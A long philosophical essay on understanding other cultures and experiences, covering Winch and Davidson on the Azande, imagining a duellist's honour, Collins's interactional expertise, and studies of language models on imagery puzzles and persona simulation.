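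Notions of death and inheritance give readers a starting point for understanding the Azande. A family that has a dead man's body opened to clear its name of witchcraft is concerned with death and with what people inherit through their fathers. Readers who would never search a body for witchcraft-substance still know what it is to worry about a dead father's reputation, or about having inherited his faults. This familiarity doesn't show, however, whether they have understood the practice correctly.

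### How much agreement understanding needs

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people need to agree about far more than this before they can understand each other at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) starts from the fact that we cannot tell what someone's words mean without knowing a good deal about what she believes, and cannot tell in any detail what she believes without understanding her words. Suppose you see a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls differ in the position of the smaller mast, so either she has misjudged where it is or she uses the word "yawl" differently from you. If her eyesight is good and she has a clear view, it is more likely that she uses the word differently. You can weigh these possibilities only because you assume that she is right about most other things, such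 as that there is a boat in front of you.

An interpreter of an unknown language must start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right, at least as the interpreter sees it. Davidson calls this assumption charity and says it is "not an option" but a requirement, because interpretation cannot begin without it. The interpreter can identify disagreements only after making this assumption. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

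The Azande fit this account, since Evans-Pritchard could work out what they believed about witches because he agreed with them about granaries, termites, chickens and fathers. Davidson's argument would refute the view that the Azande lived in a closed world of their own, but Winch did not hold that view. He says every language must have something like our concept of rationality, since people can communicate only if saying one thing rules out saying another.

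Davidson's argument has a more troublesome consequence for both sides. He holds that no general principle can force us to decide whether other people differ from us in their beliefs or in their concepts. Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande had false beliefs about what causes misfortune, while Winch thought they had a different concept of influence. As with the yawl, only more evidence about how the Azande spoke and acted could make one answer more plausible. Their distinction between rites and practical measures favours Winch, but the question about the prince and the roof favours Evans-Pritchard, so perhaps neither is right about every case.

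The principle of charity also leaves out much of what Winch wanted. Assuming that other people are right about most things is a way to find out what they believe, but someone could know all their beliefs and still not see why those beliefs matter to them, as with the brother's shame.

### A language for both ways of life

Taylor's *Understanding and Ethnocentricity*, a 1981 lecture in Delhi, takes a position between Winch's and MacIntyre's. Taylor asks the interpreter to master people's own descriptions of what they do, but not to accept them or use them in her explanation. According to the teaching notes *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Papers 2*, he rejects the idea that she must choose between their language and her own. She needs a "language of perspicuous contrast", which can present both ways of life "as alternative possibilities in relation to some human constants at work in both".

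One of Taylor's examples is a tribe that dances during a drought. An observer may call the dance a mistaken technique for producing rain, as the anthropologist James Frazer treated magic in general. Another may say that the dancers are only expressing the meanings they live by. Taylor thinks both observers separate controlling nature from expressing meaning, which the dancers do not do. In a language of contrast, one might say that all farmers depend on rain and have to live with being unable to control it. Some societies deal with these problems separately, by irrigating and by praying, while others deal with both through the dance.

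This improves on Winch's comparison with prayer, which makes it sound as if people who performed a rite for the harvest cared more about their attitude to the crops than about having something to eat. Taylor agrees with Winch that science is not a neutral standard for every activity, and that studying others should change how we see ourselves. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog likewise say that such comparisons reveal unscientific parts of our own lives that we could hardly do without.

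Taylor also concedes something to MacIntyre by allowing the interpreter to challenge what people say about themselves. If both societies want rain, she can ask which is better at getting water to its crops. Gracia Calandín, whose paper grew out of conversations with Taylor, discusses how people who move between incommensurable languages (those with no exact translations into each other) may come to judge one superior. But Taylor is not entirely free of the ethnocentricity he criticises. He says the separation between technique and expression is "not yet made" in such societies, as though they would all make it eventually.

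### A being outside the limits

Winch does not discuss machines in this essay, but one can infer an argument about them from his limiting notions. If people can begin to understand a strange society because its members, like them, are born, have sexual relations and die, then a being that does none of these things lacks that starting point. Harry Collins holds that any human culture is open to any human being. The limiting notions might explain why, but this explanation would not cover a language model. A model has no parents to whom it owes anything and no sexual life. Its developers can run many copies of it at once, stop them all, and restart one years later from the same file. One could compare training to birth and deletion to death, although deleting one copy of a file does not affect the others.

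One reply is that a language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of birth, sex and death. Its training text contains birth announcements, love letters, wills and obituaries, as well as anthropologists' reports on how different peoples bury their dead. This is more information than any traveller has had before setting out. People also rely on descriptions more than the argument suggests. Nobody remembers being born or has experienced being dead. A ten-year-old girl knows about her birth only because others have told her, and she understands a good deal about weddings although she has no sexual life.

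This reply shows that someone can understand birth, death and sex without having experienced them all. But Winch did not think of the limiting notions as experiences. When the girl learns that everyone dies, she learns something about herself and can begin to wonder what to do with the time she has, whereas a model trained on the same sentence learns something about other beings. If Winch's distinction is right, the model could think of a person's death only as Winch thinks of an animal's, as an event in the world that one may outlive.

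The argument is weak as a learning claim, because it gives no reason why a model could not learn from descriptions that a dying man may want to make peace with his brother, or why. It is stronger as a constitution claim, because no description of death can make a model mortal. But, as with promises, the constitution claim needs the further premise that understanding other people's mortality includes being mortal oneself, and Winch does not argue for this in his essay.

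A model could also compare two human societies, for instance by describing Zande rites and Christian prayer in terms fair to both. It might do this better than an anthropologist who knows only two societies well. But neither way of life would be the model's own, so the comparison would not extend its way of life in the way Winch wanted, or obviously change how it understood itself. Its account might still be correct, and a reader could use it to extend her own way of life.

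Models use the same words as people, but that doesn't settle whether they share the concepts. Davidson imagines a minister who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions. For all the minister can tell, people may use the new phrases exactly as they used the old ones. Conversely, a model might lack mortal speakers' concept of death even if everyone accepts the sentences in which it uses the word. A better test would be to ask a model for advice when it matters that life is short. For example, a woman with a year to live might ask whether to finish her book or spend the time with her children. If the model could help her think about this as well as a wise friend could, that would be evidence that understanding mortal people does not require being one.

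## Understanding by imagination, in people and in machines

A friend who advises a woman with a year to live is usually not dying himself, so he has to imagine her position. Winch and Taylor both allowed that imagination can sometimes substitute for taking part. How well it does so depends on what the person starts from, how he uses it, and whether he can discover his mistakes.

### An insult at dinner

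Suppose that in a British garrison in 1810, a captain accuses a lieutenant, in front of a dozen other officers, of lying about a horse he had sold. The next morning the lieutenant sends a friend to ask for an apology, and the captain refuses. Two days later they fight a duel with pistols at twelve paces, and both miss. They shake hands, and the lieutenant writes home that his honour is safe. Two centuries later, a woman reading his letters cannot see why, since the duel did not show whether he had lied about the horse.

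She starts from her own memories and from concepts she already has. Somebody once called her a liar at work, and she remembers her face burning. She also knows what an insult, an apology and a reputation are. She then adapts these memories and concepts to the lieutenant's situation by imagining that she will have to eat with these people every night for years and has no manager to complain to. From this she forms an expectation of what he would feel, what he would do, and what he would accept as a reason for doing it.

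She first supposes that he wanted revenge, because that is what she had wanted. But a man who wants revenge does not make sure that his enemy has an equally good pistol, or shake his hand when both have missed. She next supposes that he was defending his reputation for honesty, as she might by suing for libel, but in his letters he is appalled when his brother suggests going to court. So she tries the idea that the captain had treated him as someone people could safely insult, and that he faced a loaded pistol to show he was not. This would also explain why he did not challenge a groom who had called him a liar the year before, since only an equal could threaten his honour.

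She may still be wrong in ways she can't foresee. She might think that a generous man would fire into the air, and that his friends would admire him for it. The duelling rules that Irish gentlemen adopted at Clonmel in 1777 forbid this. The gentlemen reasoned that a man with no real grievance should not have issued a challenge, and that a man who knew he was in the wrong should have apologised before he arrived. She probably would not have thought of this reasoning, although she can follow it once she has read it.

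She used her imagination to form hypotheses, and she needed the letters and the rules to decide which to discard. Her feeling of having understood was not a reliable guide, because she had also felt it when she was wrong about revenge.

### Thinking the lieutenant's thoughts

The British philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood thought that all history depends on imagining of this kind. In *The Idea of History*, he says that historians understand past actions by re-enacting in their own minds the thoughts behind them. He lectured on the historical imagination at Oxford in 1935. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood*, lectures he gave in those years formed the basis of the book, which appeared in 1946, after his death.

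Collingwood describes how a historian might do this with a Roman emperor's edict. Besides translating the words, the historian has to picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out the possible ways of dealing with it, and see the reasons for choosing one of them. In this way he goes through the reasoning that led to the edict. Collingwood denies that this is a "passive surrender" to another mind, because the historian uses everything he knows about politics and judges the reasoning as he goes.

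The reader can do the same with the lieutenant, who must live in his regiment for years. If he ignores the captain's remark, the other officers will think they can say what they like to him. If he sues, he admits that he needs someone else to protect him. If he hits the captain, he commits a worse offence than the one he is complaining about. His only remaining option is to challenge the captain to a duel. The reader has worked out this conclusion herself, instead of just recording that he reached it. If she couldn't, either she missed a premise or he reasoned badly, and she would need more evidence to tell which.

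Collingwood also made the stranger claim that the historian revives the very act of thinking, as well as what the person thought. *Acts of Thought and Re-Enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* (Robson, 2024) examines this claim, which most commentators have ignored or rejected. If Carol thinks something in the library on Wednesday and Harold thinks the same thing in his study on Thursday, there seem to be two acts of thinking. Even if Collingwood was wrong, the reader can understand the lieutenant's choice by reasoning as he did, in a separate act in another century.

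A more serious problem is that re-enactment seems to leave out feeling. Collingwood wrote in *The Idea of History* that we shall never know how the flowers smelt in Epicurus's garden, because historians can recover thoughts but not sensations. Critics complained that he had excluded emotions as well, though he included them in *The Principles of History*, a manuscript found in the 1990s. Without them, his method could hardly explain duels. One of the lieutenant's premises is that he could not bear to have the others despise him. If the reader notes this premise without feeling its force, the lieutenant seems to have made an absurd mistake in valuing good company at dinner above his life.

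### Following honour without believing in it

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an observer can feel the force of other people's values without accepting them. He wrote about thick concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. Someone who accuses a man of it gives a reason for treating him differently, but has to withdraw the accusation if he broke no agreement. Among officers, "dishonoured" worked in much the same way. It gave them a reason not to dine with a man, but they would have to give up that reason if he turned out to have challenged his accuser that same night.

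Queloz and Krishnan report in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein* that Williams first met a central part of his view in an Oxford class that Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Basil Mitchell gave in 1954. The idea was that nobody can see how people extend a thick concept to new cases without sharing the perspective that gives the concept its point. Williams thought an observer could share this perspective in imagination alone, and he called the result the "ethnographic stance". Like a good ethnographer, the observer understands a set of concepts from the inside but knows there are alternatives.

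Such an observer can predict when the officers will call a remark an insult, and can even join in when they argue about a doubtful case, but the concept is still not his own. Williams compares it to school slang that only the pupils are allowed to use. Outsiders can learn exactly what each word refers to and can report what a pupil said, but if they use the words themselves, people will either object or mistake them for pupils. Similarly, the reader can write that a refusal to fight would have dishonoured the lieutenant in the eyes of his regiment, but she can't say simply that it would have dishonoured him unless she thinks such a refusal is a disgrace.

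Some people in duelling societies did not believe in duelling. Before Aaron Burr killed him in a duel in 1804, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that he strongly opposed the practice on moral and religious principle. He fought partly because he thought refusing would end his usefulness in public life. Hamilton surely understood honour as well as the men who believed in it, which supports Williams. However, he had something to lose that the reader does not, because other people could dishonour him.

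The American philosopher Cora Diamond makes more of this difference in her article "Losing Your Concepts" (1988). She argues that grasping a concept involves being able to take part in life with it, as well as knowing which things to group under it. In *Animals*, Crary quotes Diamond's related remark that we won't discover the difference between human beings and animals by studying dolphins or Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned to use signs, because that difference is "a central concept for human life". People give a baby a name without first classifying her as human and looking up what to do. In the same way, an officer lives with the concept of honour when he words a letter to avoid giving offence, or pays a gambling debt before he pays his tailor.

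This sounds like the constitution claim, but it does not necessarily exclude people born after duelling ended, because Diamond also gives literature an important part in moral understanding. Moyal-Sharrock quotes her view that philosophical argument contains such understanding only "in a diminished and distorted way". Crary describes Diamond's discussion of a poem in which Walter de la Mare invites readers to see a titmouse as a "tiny son of life" and not merely as a biological thing. A reader can try out this attitude without learning any new facts about titmice, and a good novel about a regiment could let her try out the lieutenant's attitude to honour.

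Reading a novel differs from taking part, because the officers can't snub the reader and she can stop whenever she likes. But if Diamond requires only the ability to take part, the reader may have acquired it. Someone who had read enough might know how to behave in the officers' mess in 1810.

### Experiences that may be out of reach

A reader who has never waited for someone to shoot at her may be unable to imagine what it is like. The American philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people cannot imagine some experiences before they have them. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from Jackson's story of Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Paul adds that Mary cannot tell in advance whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew that it would delight her, she would not know what it is like to feel delight while seeing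 red, because nothing she has experienced is similar enough for her to work it out.

Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if someone learns what it is like by having it and could not have learned this any other way. She argues that having a first child is such an experience. It can also be personally transformative, meaning it replaces some of the things a person cares about most. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like.

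Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, replies that people underestimate imagination. Someone who has hiked several desert trails can form a good idea of a new one by adding to, subtracting from and modifying what she remembers. Kind calls this "imaginative scaffolding" and thinks it can also work for much less familiar experiences. People who have loved their parents, their friends and a dog have material for imagining how they would love a child. But imagining is a skill that takes practice, like juggling, and Kind suspects that most future parents give up within minutes. She also doubts that anyone can say clearly which experiences are new in kind. Durian, a fruit that tastes like almost nothing else, may be new in kind to someone who has never eaten it, but it is less clear whether a pear is to someone who has eaten apples.

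Kind even sees some hope for Mary. Trained musicians can hear an unfamiliar chord in their heads if someone tells them the notes. If the experience of red also has parts that nobody has noticed yet, Mary might be able to build it from experiences she has had. Kind presents this only as a possibility.

Kind's most convincing examples of skilled imaginers are people whose results others could check. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, tested cattle-handling equipment in her imagination before anyone built it, and it worked as she had predicted. No such test exists for imagining parental love. Kind mentions that a few people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine it before having children, and all of them said they had got it more or less right. But their memories of what they had imagined may have changed after their children were born.

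The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts a similar objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, and Paul's reply. Harman argued that someone who has cared for a much younger brother or sister has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that such a person might already have had the transformative experience. This reply is consistent, but it makes Paul's claim hard to test, because she can say the same of anyone who imagines parenthood correctly. Randell, in *Familiar transformative experiences*, points out a difficulty for Paul's critics too. If people can imagine these experiences in advance, it is unclear how having them could be transformative in Paul's sense.

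Nomy Arpaly, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, thinks people often imagine badly because they overlook details. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though they could work this out without being giraffes. In the same way, the reader might forget that the lieutenant would have spent the evening before the duel writing to his mother. She can correct this kind of error by reading more letters, but on Paul's view no amount of reading would tell Mary what red looks like.

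Paul's argument matters less for the concept of honour than it might seem. Before his first duel, the lieutenant had never faced a pistol either, yet he already knew what honour was. Unlike the reader, he had grown up among people who would have despised him for refusing to fight. This is also a difference in experience, but imaginative scaffolding is more likely to bridge it, since most people have at some time feared contempt.

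### What a machine would start from

In a passage that Kind quotes, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974, "Our own experience provides the basic material for our imagination". If he was right, and if language models experience nothing, they lack that material. A model can write that the lieutenant's face burned, because writers often mention burning faces after insults, but it would only be reusing what other people had felt or imagined. Kind's optimism about scaffolding does not help the model, because it would have no experiences to modify.

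The best case for the model is that the reader's concepts helped her more than her experience did. Remembering her own anger led her to think of revenge, and she corrected that mistake by thinking about pistols, handshakes, courts and grooms. Collingwood's historian also works mainly with concepts when he considers the emperor's situation, alternatives and reasons. *Having a Concept Has a Cost* describes how concepts can give people direct access to each other's thoughts. Anyone who has the concepts of a car and of New York can understand someone's belief that there are cars in New York by grasping the same content, without first needing a theory about that person. If imagining another person's life mostly means recombining concepts, text may supply enough of them, and a model's training text may well include more duellists' letters, rule books and period novels than the reader will ever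 open.

A defender of experience can answer that the reader's memory was still right that insults hurt, which is more basic than revenge. If she had never minded what anyone thought of her, she could have learned every rule of duelling and still wondered why the two men went to the duel. Someone defending the model can reply that text also describes how much insults hurt and what people will risk because of them. This raises the same difficulty as the brother's shame, which is whether knowing about a feeling can replace having it. No experiment settles this directly, but researchers can test whether models combine concepts into something new, and whether models that speak as particular people resemble those people.

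### A D, a J and an umbrella

If you imagine turning a capital D ninety degrees to the left and attaching a capital J to the middle of its lower edge, the result looks like an umbrella. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah used puzzles like this in a 1989 study, and psychologists have generally thought that people solve them by forming a mental picture.

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 such puzzles to language models and to 100 people. They adapted 12 from the 1989 study and invented the other 48, so that models could not have learned the answers from their training text. Each person listened to recordings of 15 puzzles, and could replay them but not draw. Another 376 people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer described a picture of the final shape. McCarty and Morales also rated the answers and averaged their ratings with the other raters'.

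| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons with people. Making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 18, which gives 0.0028. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro did better than people by this standard. McCarty and Morales also count o3 among the models that did better, although its p-value of 0.0067 misses the threshold.

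The models seem to have solved the puzzles by working through them in words. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with the least reasoning before answering and 3.35 with the most. When the researchers had o3 generate a picture at each step, its score fell to 2.77. McCarty and Morales suggest that language alone may be enough for tasks that seemed to require mental pictures.

The scores don't fully support that conclusion. The models that beat people all accept images as well as text, so they may have learned about shapes from pictures. The text-only Qwen 3 had the worst score. Qwen 3 VL, which accepts images, did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because they could use their written reasoning as notes, while the people had to keep everything in their heads.

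Between 1% and 4% of people say they have no mental images, and they do almost as well as others on many tasks of this kind. One of the 100 participants had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about how vivid people's mental images are, but came fifth on the puzzles. Across all participants, those with more vivid images did no better. McCarty and Morales discuss the possibility that imagining how things are arranged is a separate ability from imagining how they look, and that the puzzles depend mainly on arrangement. If so, even people may not need mental images to solve them.

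The study is good evidence that some models can combine familiar concepts into something new and recognise the result, which is part of what the reader did with the lieutenant. But the instructions specified what to combine and in what order, while the reader had to discover for herself that it mattered whether the person who insulted the lieutenant was his equal. She also noticed when an idea had failed. In the study, people said they did not know the answer 54 times in 1,500 attempts, and the models never said so.

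### Speaking as someone else

Researchers can ask a model to imagine being a particular kind of person and compare its answers with what such people say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, in July and August 2023. They told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision living in America. They covered 16 such identities and recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered as members of a group and others as they thought its members would. Harry Collins's imitation games also compare members with pretenders, but a human judge makes the comparison.

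Wang and colleagues compared the answers using six numerical measures. For one measure, software turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. For each of a model's answers, the researchers found the closest answer by a member of the group and the closest by an outsider. For example, a model's answer at a distance of 0.30 from the member's answer and 0.22 from the outsider's counted as more like an outsider's. They then averaged the distances over 100 answers. With six measures and four models, each question gave 24 comparisons for each group.

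One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, this was true in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive, because the groups' answers hardly differed.

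When GPT-4 gave views on immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. A blind person asked about immigration is more likely to talk about immigration itself. Sighted people who pretend to be blind can make the same mistake, because they are concentrating on blindness. Wang and colleagues mention a history of research that used blindfolded sighted people in place of blind people, who deal with the world differently.

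The models made mistakes like those of the study's outsiders, who had bodies, feelings and ordinary American lives, so the mistakes are poor evidence that models fail because they lack experience. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the training text, which rarely indicates who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people, so a model given this phrase tends to continue as an outsider would.

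As a remedy, they tried giving the models names such as Darnell Pierre instead of descriptions such as "a Black man". The answers for Black men and Black women were then often, but not always, closer to those of group members, though they still did not match them fully. A name presumably makes a model draw on different parts of what it has learned, since it gives the model no new experience. The reader has a similar problem, because most of what she knows about duels comes from novelists and film-makers who never fought one. She can correct for this by choosing the letters over the films, and a model might do better if given the opening of a real letter instead of an instruction to speak as a duellist.

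Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. For example, when the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. The researchers attribute this to the penalty developers use in training, which they say favors the more likely answer.

This explanation is doubtful. Suppose that 70% of a group would answer a question yes and 30% no. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 receives an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.99 receives 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever the answer is no. The penalty is therefore lower for a model that matches the variety in its text. The later adjustment towards high-scoring answers is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it made the two GPT models especially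 uniform. They also tried making GPT-4 choose less probable words more often, but it began to write nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

All four models are now old. Wang and colleagues expect both problems to persist as long as developers train models on the same kind of text in the same way, but they make no claim about models trained on text that identifies its authors. If the lack of variety persists, it would limit what a reader could learn about honour from a model, because men who followed the same rules could disagree about whether honour was worth dying for. If a model's answers always reflected the typical view, they might explain the lieutenant well but not Hamilton, who died in a duel although he thought duelling was wrong.

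## Learning concepts from talk alone or on other people's authority

The British sociologist Harry Collins argues that people come to understand many practices by talking with those who take part in them, without taking part themselves. The woman reading the lieutenant's letters cannot ask him anything, but a regimental surgeon who dined with the officers every night could have asked why the lieutenant challenged the captain and not the groom. The officers would have laughed at the surgeon's mistakes until he stopped making them, and he might have learned to discuss honour as well as they did without ever fighting a duel. Some philosophers of language have described an easier route, in which a person uses a word as best she can and leaves it to others to settle what it applies to.

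### Separating language from practice

Collins started from Winch's discussion of germs. As Collins reads it, the concept of a germ makes sense only together with what people do about hygiene. Without the concept, a surgeon's scrubbing would look like a strange ritual. And if surgeons who spoke of germs kept operating in bloodstained waistcoats, their talk would be empty.

Collins accepts this about communities but not about individuals. Most people who know what a germ is have never scrubbed for an operation. Collins and Evans (2015) call this idea the "separation principle" in *Expertise Revisited I*. A community needs both the language and the practice, since nobody would talk about tennis if nobody played it, but one person can come to understand tennis by spending enough time talking with players.

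In 1996, Collins applied the same idea to Wittgenstein's lion. He thought we would not understand a talking lion because most of its friends would have lions' bodies and interests. But a cub that could learn to talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs, even though its legs would prevent it from sitting on one.

Collins calls this kind of fluency interactional expertise, and he does not think people can get it from books. In 1974 he published a study of scientists trying to build a new type of laser. They had detailed published instructions, but none succeeded without spending time with people who had already built one. He thinks conversation conveys much that nobody writes down. Speaking fluently is also a practice, which people learn by speaking with those who already do it well. The officers correct the surgeon at their table and he can argue back, so he takes part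 in their talk about duels, though not in the duels themselves.

Collins's best general argument is that complicated work would be impossible without interactional expertise. In a large physics project, each specialist can do only one or two of the jobs but has to plan around all the others. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) mentions Francis Halzen, who directs IceCube, a detector made from a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. Halzen is a theoretician with no special skill in building instruments, and he had never been to the Pole. He often visited the workshop near his university where engineers made the parts, but he said he went to talk to them, not to be near the apparatus.

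### An argument about noise

Collins tested the idea on himself by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project. LIGO's new detectors had arms 4 kilometres long, a hundred times longer than the prototype's 40-metre arms. Barish said the new detectors only had to match the prototype's noise level, because the longer arms would make them a hundred times more sensitive.

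Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the machine. It had not, but the large detectors would have to use it. Collins then asked whether power recycling might add noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it might, but thought such noise would be a tedious technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

Collins had never built a detector, yet he found a gap in the director's argument. He was defending the views of a LIGO scientist who disagreed with Barish, so it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning was his own. He has also reported that he tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by talking with people who worked on it, but never came to understand it.

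In 2007 Collins and Evans proposed the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become so fluent that no test involving language alone could distinguish her from them. They meant it as a bold conjecture for others to try to refute, but they admit that a fair test is hard to arrange. Someone who fails may have had too little conversation, and someone who passes may have learned partly by watching or joining in. A defender can therefore explain away almost any failure, which makes the hypothesis less bold than it sounds.

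### Madeleine

In a 1985 book, the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who had been blind and severely disabled from birth. She could not perform simple tasks for herself, but she spoke fluently. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat cited her case to dispute Dreyfus's claim that intelligence requires a body. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could learn a language through conversation, a computer might too.

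Collins sided with Lenat about Madeleine, but he thought computers could not be intelligent. His reason was a different one, that nobody could bring them up in a society. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) says that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual can learn it without such a body.

Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima later added that she had plenty of ordinary experience, since people had loved, fed, washed and carried her, and she could thank them or complain. Collins and Evans accept this description for the sake of argument, but answer that nothing in the accounts of Madeleine limits her conversation to food and comfort. She could also discuss lives she had no chance of leading, and they think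 only conversation could have taught her about those.

Madeleine's case is a good reply to anyone who thinks that each concept requires its own practice. Dreyfus came close to that view. According to Collins, he claimed that a sports coach must have played at the highest level. But the critics are right that Madeleine grew up among people who cared for her, so her case does not show what someone could learn from talk alone. Collins and Evans also admit that Sacks's account of her, which he wrote for other reasons, is not reliable evidence on this question.

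### How to score an imitation game

Collins and his colleagues looked for better evidence with imitation games. The computer scientist Alan Turing had based his test for machines on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and Collins went back to using only people. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* that the simplest version has three players. A judge and one other player belong to the same group, and the third, the pretender, does not. The judge invents questions, usually six to eight, that she thinks only a member could answer well. Both other players reply in writing, and she has to say which is the pretender.

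The researchers combine the judges' final decisions into a pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

"All guesses" includes those of judges who could not decide. The pass rate is 0% if the judges are always right and 100% if they are right and wrong equally often, as they would be if they tossed a coin.

If 60 out of 100 judgements are right, 30 are wrong and 10 are undecided, the pass rate is 1 − (60 − 30)/100, or 70%. To find the margin of error, we score each right judgement as 1, each wrong one as −1 and each undecided one as 0. The scores average 0.3 and their squares average 0.9, so the variance is 0.9 − 0.3², or 0.81, and the standard deviation is 0.9. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.09. Twice this is 0.18, so the pass rate is 70% give or take about 18 percentage points.

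The largest games use about 200 dialogues, with two judges for each. Collins and colleagues say that at this size a difference of 10 to 15 points between two pass rates is statistically significant. With 400 judgements in each game, the same method gives a threshold of about 13 points, but it assumes that the judgements are independent. Two judges who read the same dialogue may well be misled by the same clever answer, so the true threshold is probably somewhat higher.

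### Colour, pitch and gravitational waves

In 2006 Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Martin Hall published *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which compared how well colour-blind people could pretend to see colours normally with how well people without perfect pitch could pretend to have it. Perfect pitch is the ability to identify a note just by hearing it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about red and green all their lives, but people without perfect pitch seldom hear people who have it talk about it. If talk is what matters, the colour-blind people should be better at pretending.

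Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports experiments in which judges could not tell colour-blind people from others by talking to them about colour. More generally, only people with long exposure to a group's language passed as members in the experiments.

Ribeiro later doubted this explanation. He and Lima argued that the result depended partly on the judges. The researchers had also run the colour game in reverse, with colour-blind judges questioning people who pretended to be colour-blind. Those judges knew that other people wrongly think colour-blind drivers rely on the position of a traffic light, so they could catch pretenders by asking about traffic lights. A judge with normal colour vision has no comparable question to ask, because she has rarely had to think about what makes her different from colour-blind people.

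Collins and Evans reply that the colour-blind judges must have learned what others believe by talking with them, and that this is itself interactional expertise. They also point out that a pretender has to give plausible answers even to a weak judge. Both points are fair, but a high pass rate can overstate what a pretender understands if the judge doesn't know what to ask.

Collins also played the game himself, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a real physicist's. Seven could not decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist. By the formula, his pass rate was 1 − (0 − 2)/9, or 122%. The score exceeds 100% because more judges chose Collins than the real physicist, though only two of the nine made a choice.

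Collins and Evans report that judges in the game could not ask mathematical questions, or personal ones such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The researchers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of each writer's style.

The ban on personal questions seems reasonable, since knowing a supervisor's name has little to do with understanding physics. The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. Collins and Evans argued that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when reviewing grant proposals, and that many do not need it at all. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their 2007 book, reports that an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer mathematics was central to the work. A written calculation also seems to fall within "any test involving language alone". The game therefore shows that Collins could discuss the physics convincingly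 in words, which is less than the strong hypothesis claims.

### Blind people posing as sighted

Collins and Evans expected the strong hypothesis to fail for blind people. They ran games in which blind people posed as sighted and sighted people posed as blind. Collins and colleagues report that blind pretenders succeeded 86% of the time and sighted pretenders 13%. If these are pass rates and no judge was undecided, sighted judges identified the blind pretender about 57% of the time, and blind judges identified the sighted pretender about 93% of the time.

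One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball was out. The blind pretender answered that a player is seldom level with the line, and that a millimetre is so small that even a line judge could not tell. Many sighted people could not give a better answer. However, the blind participants in these games had lost their sight in their first years, not at birth. The researchers told the judges to ask only about adult life, but the participants' early sight may still have helped them. Collins and Evans have since suggested that the hypothesis may need changing for some conditions present from birth, because these affect the developing brain.

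Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea differently in *The Modified Imitation Game*. Eight blind and eight sighted people imagined crossing a busy street and said aloud what they would do and notice. Each did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind people had been blind from birth, although most of the eight could see a little, such as a moving hand.

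The researchers showed the resulting 32 descriptions, one at a time, to 221 judges, who had to say whether each was genuine. This gave 7,072 judgements. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely dealt with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

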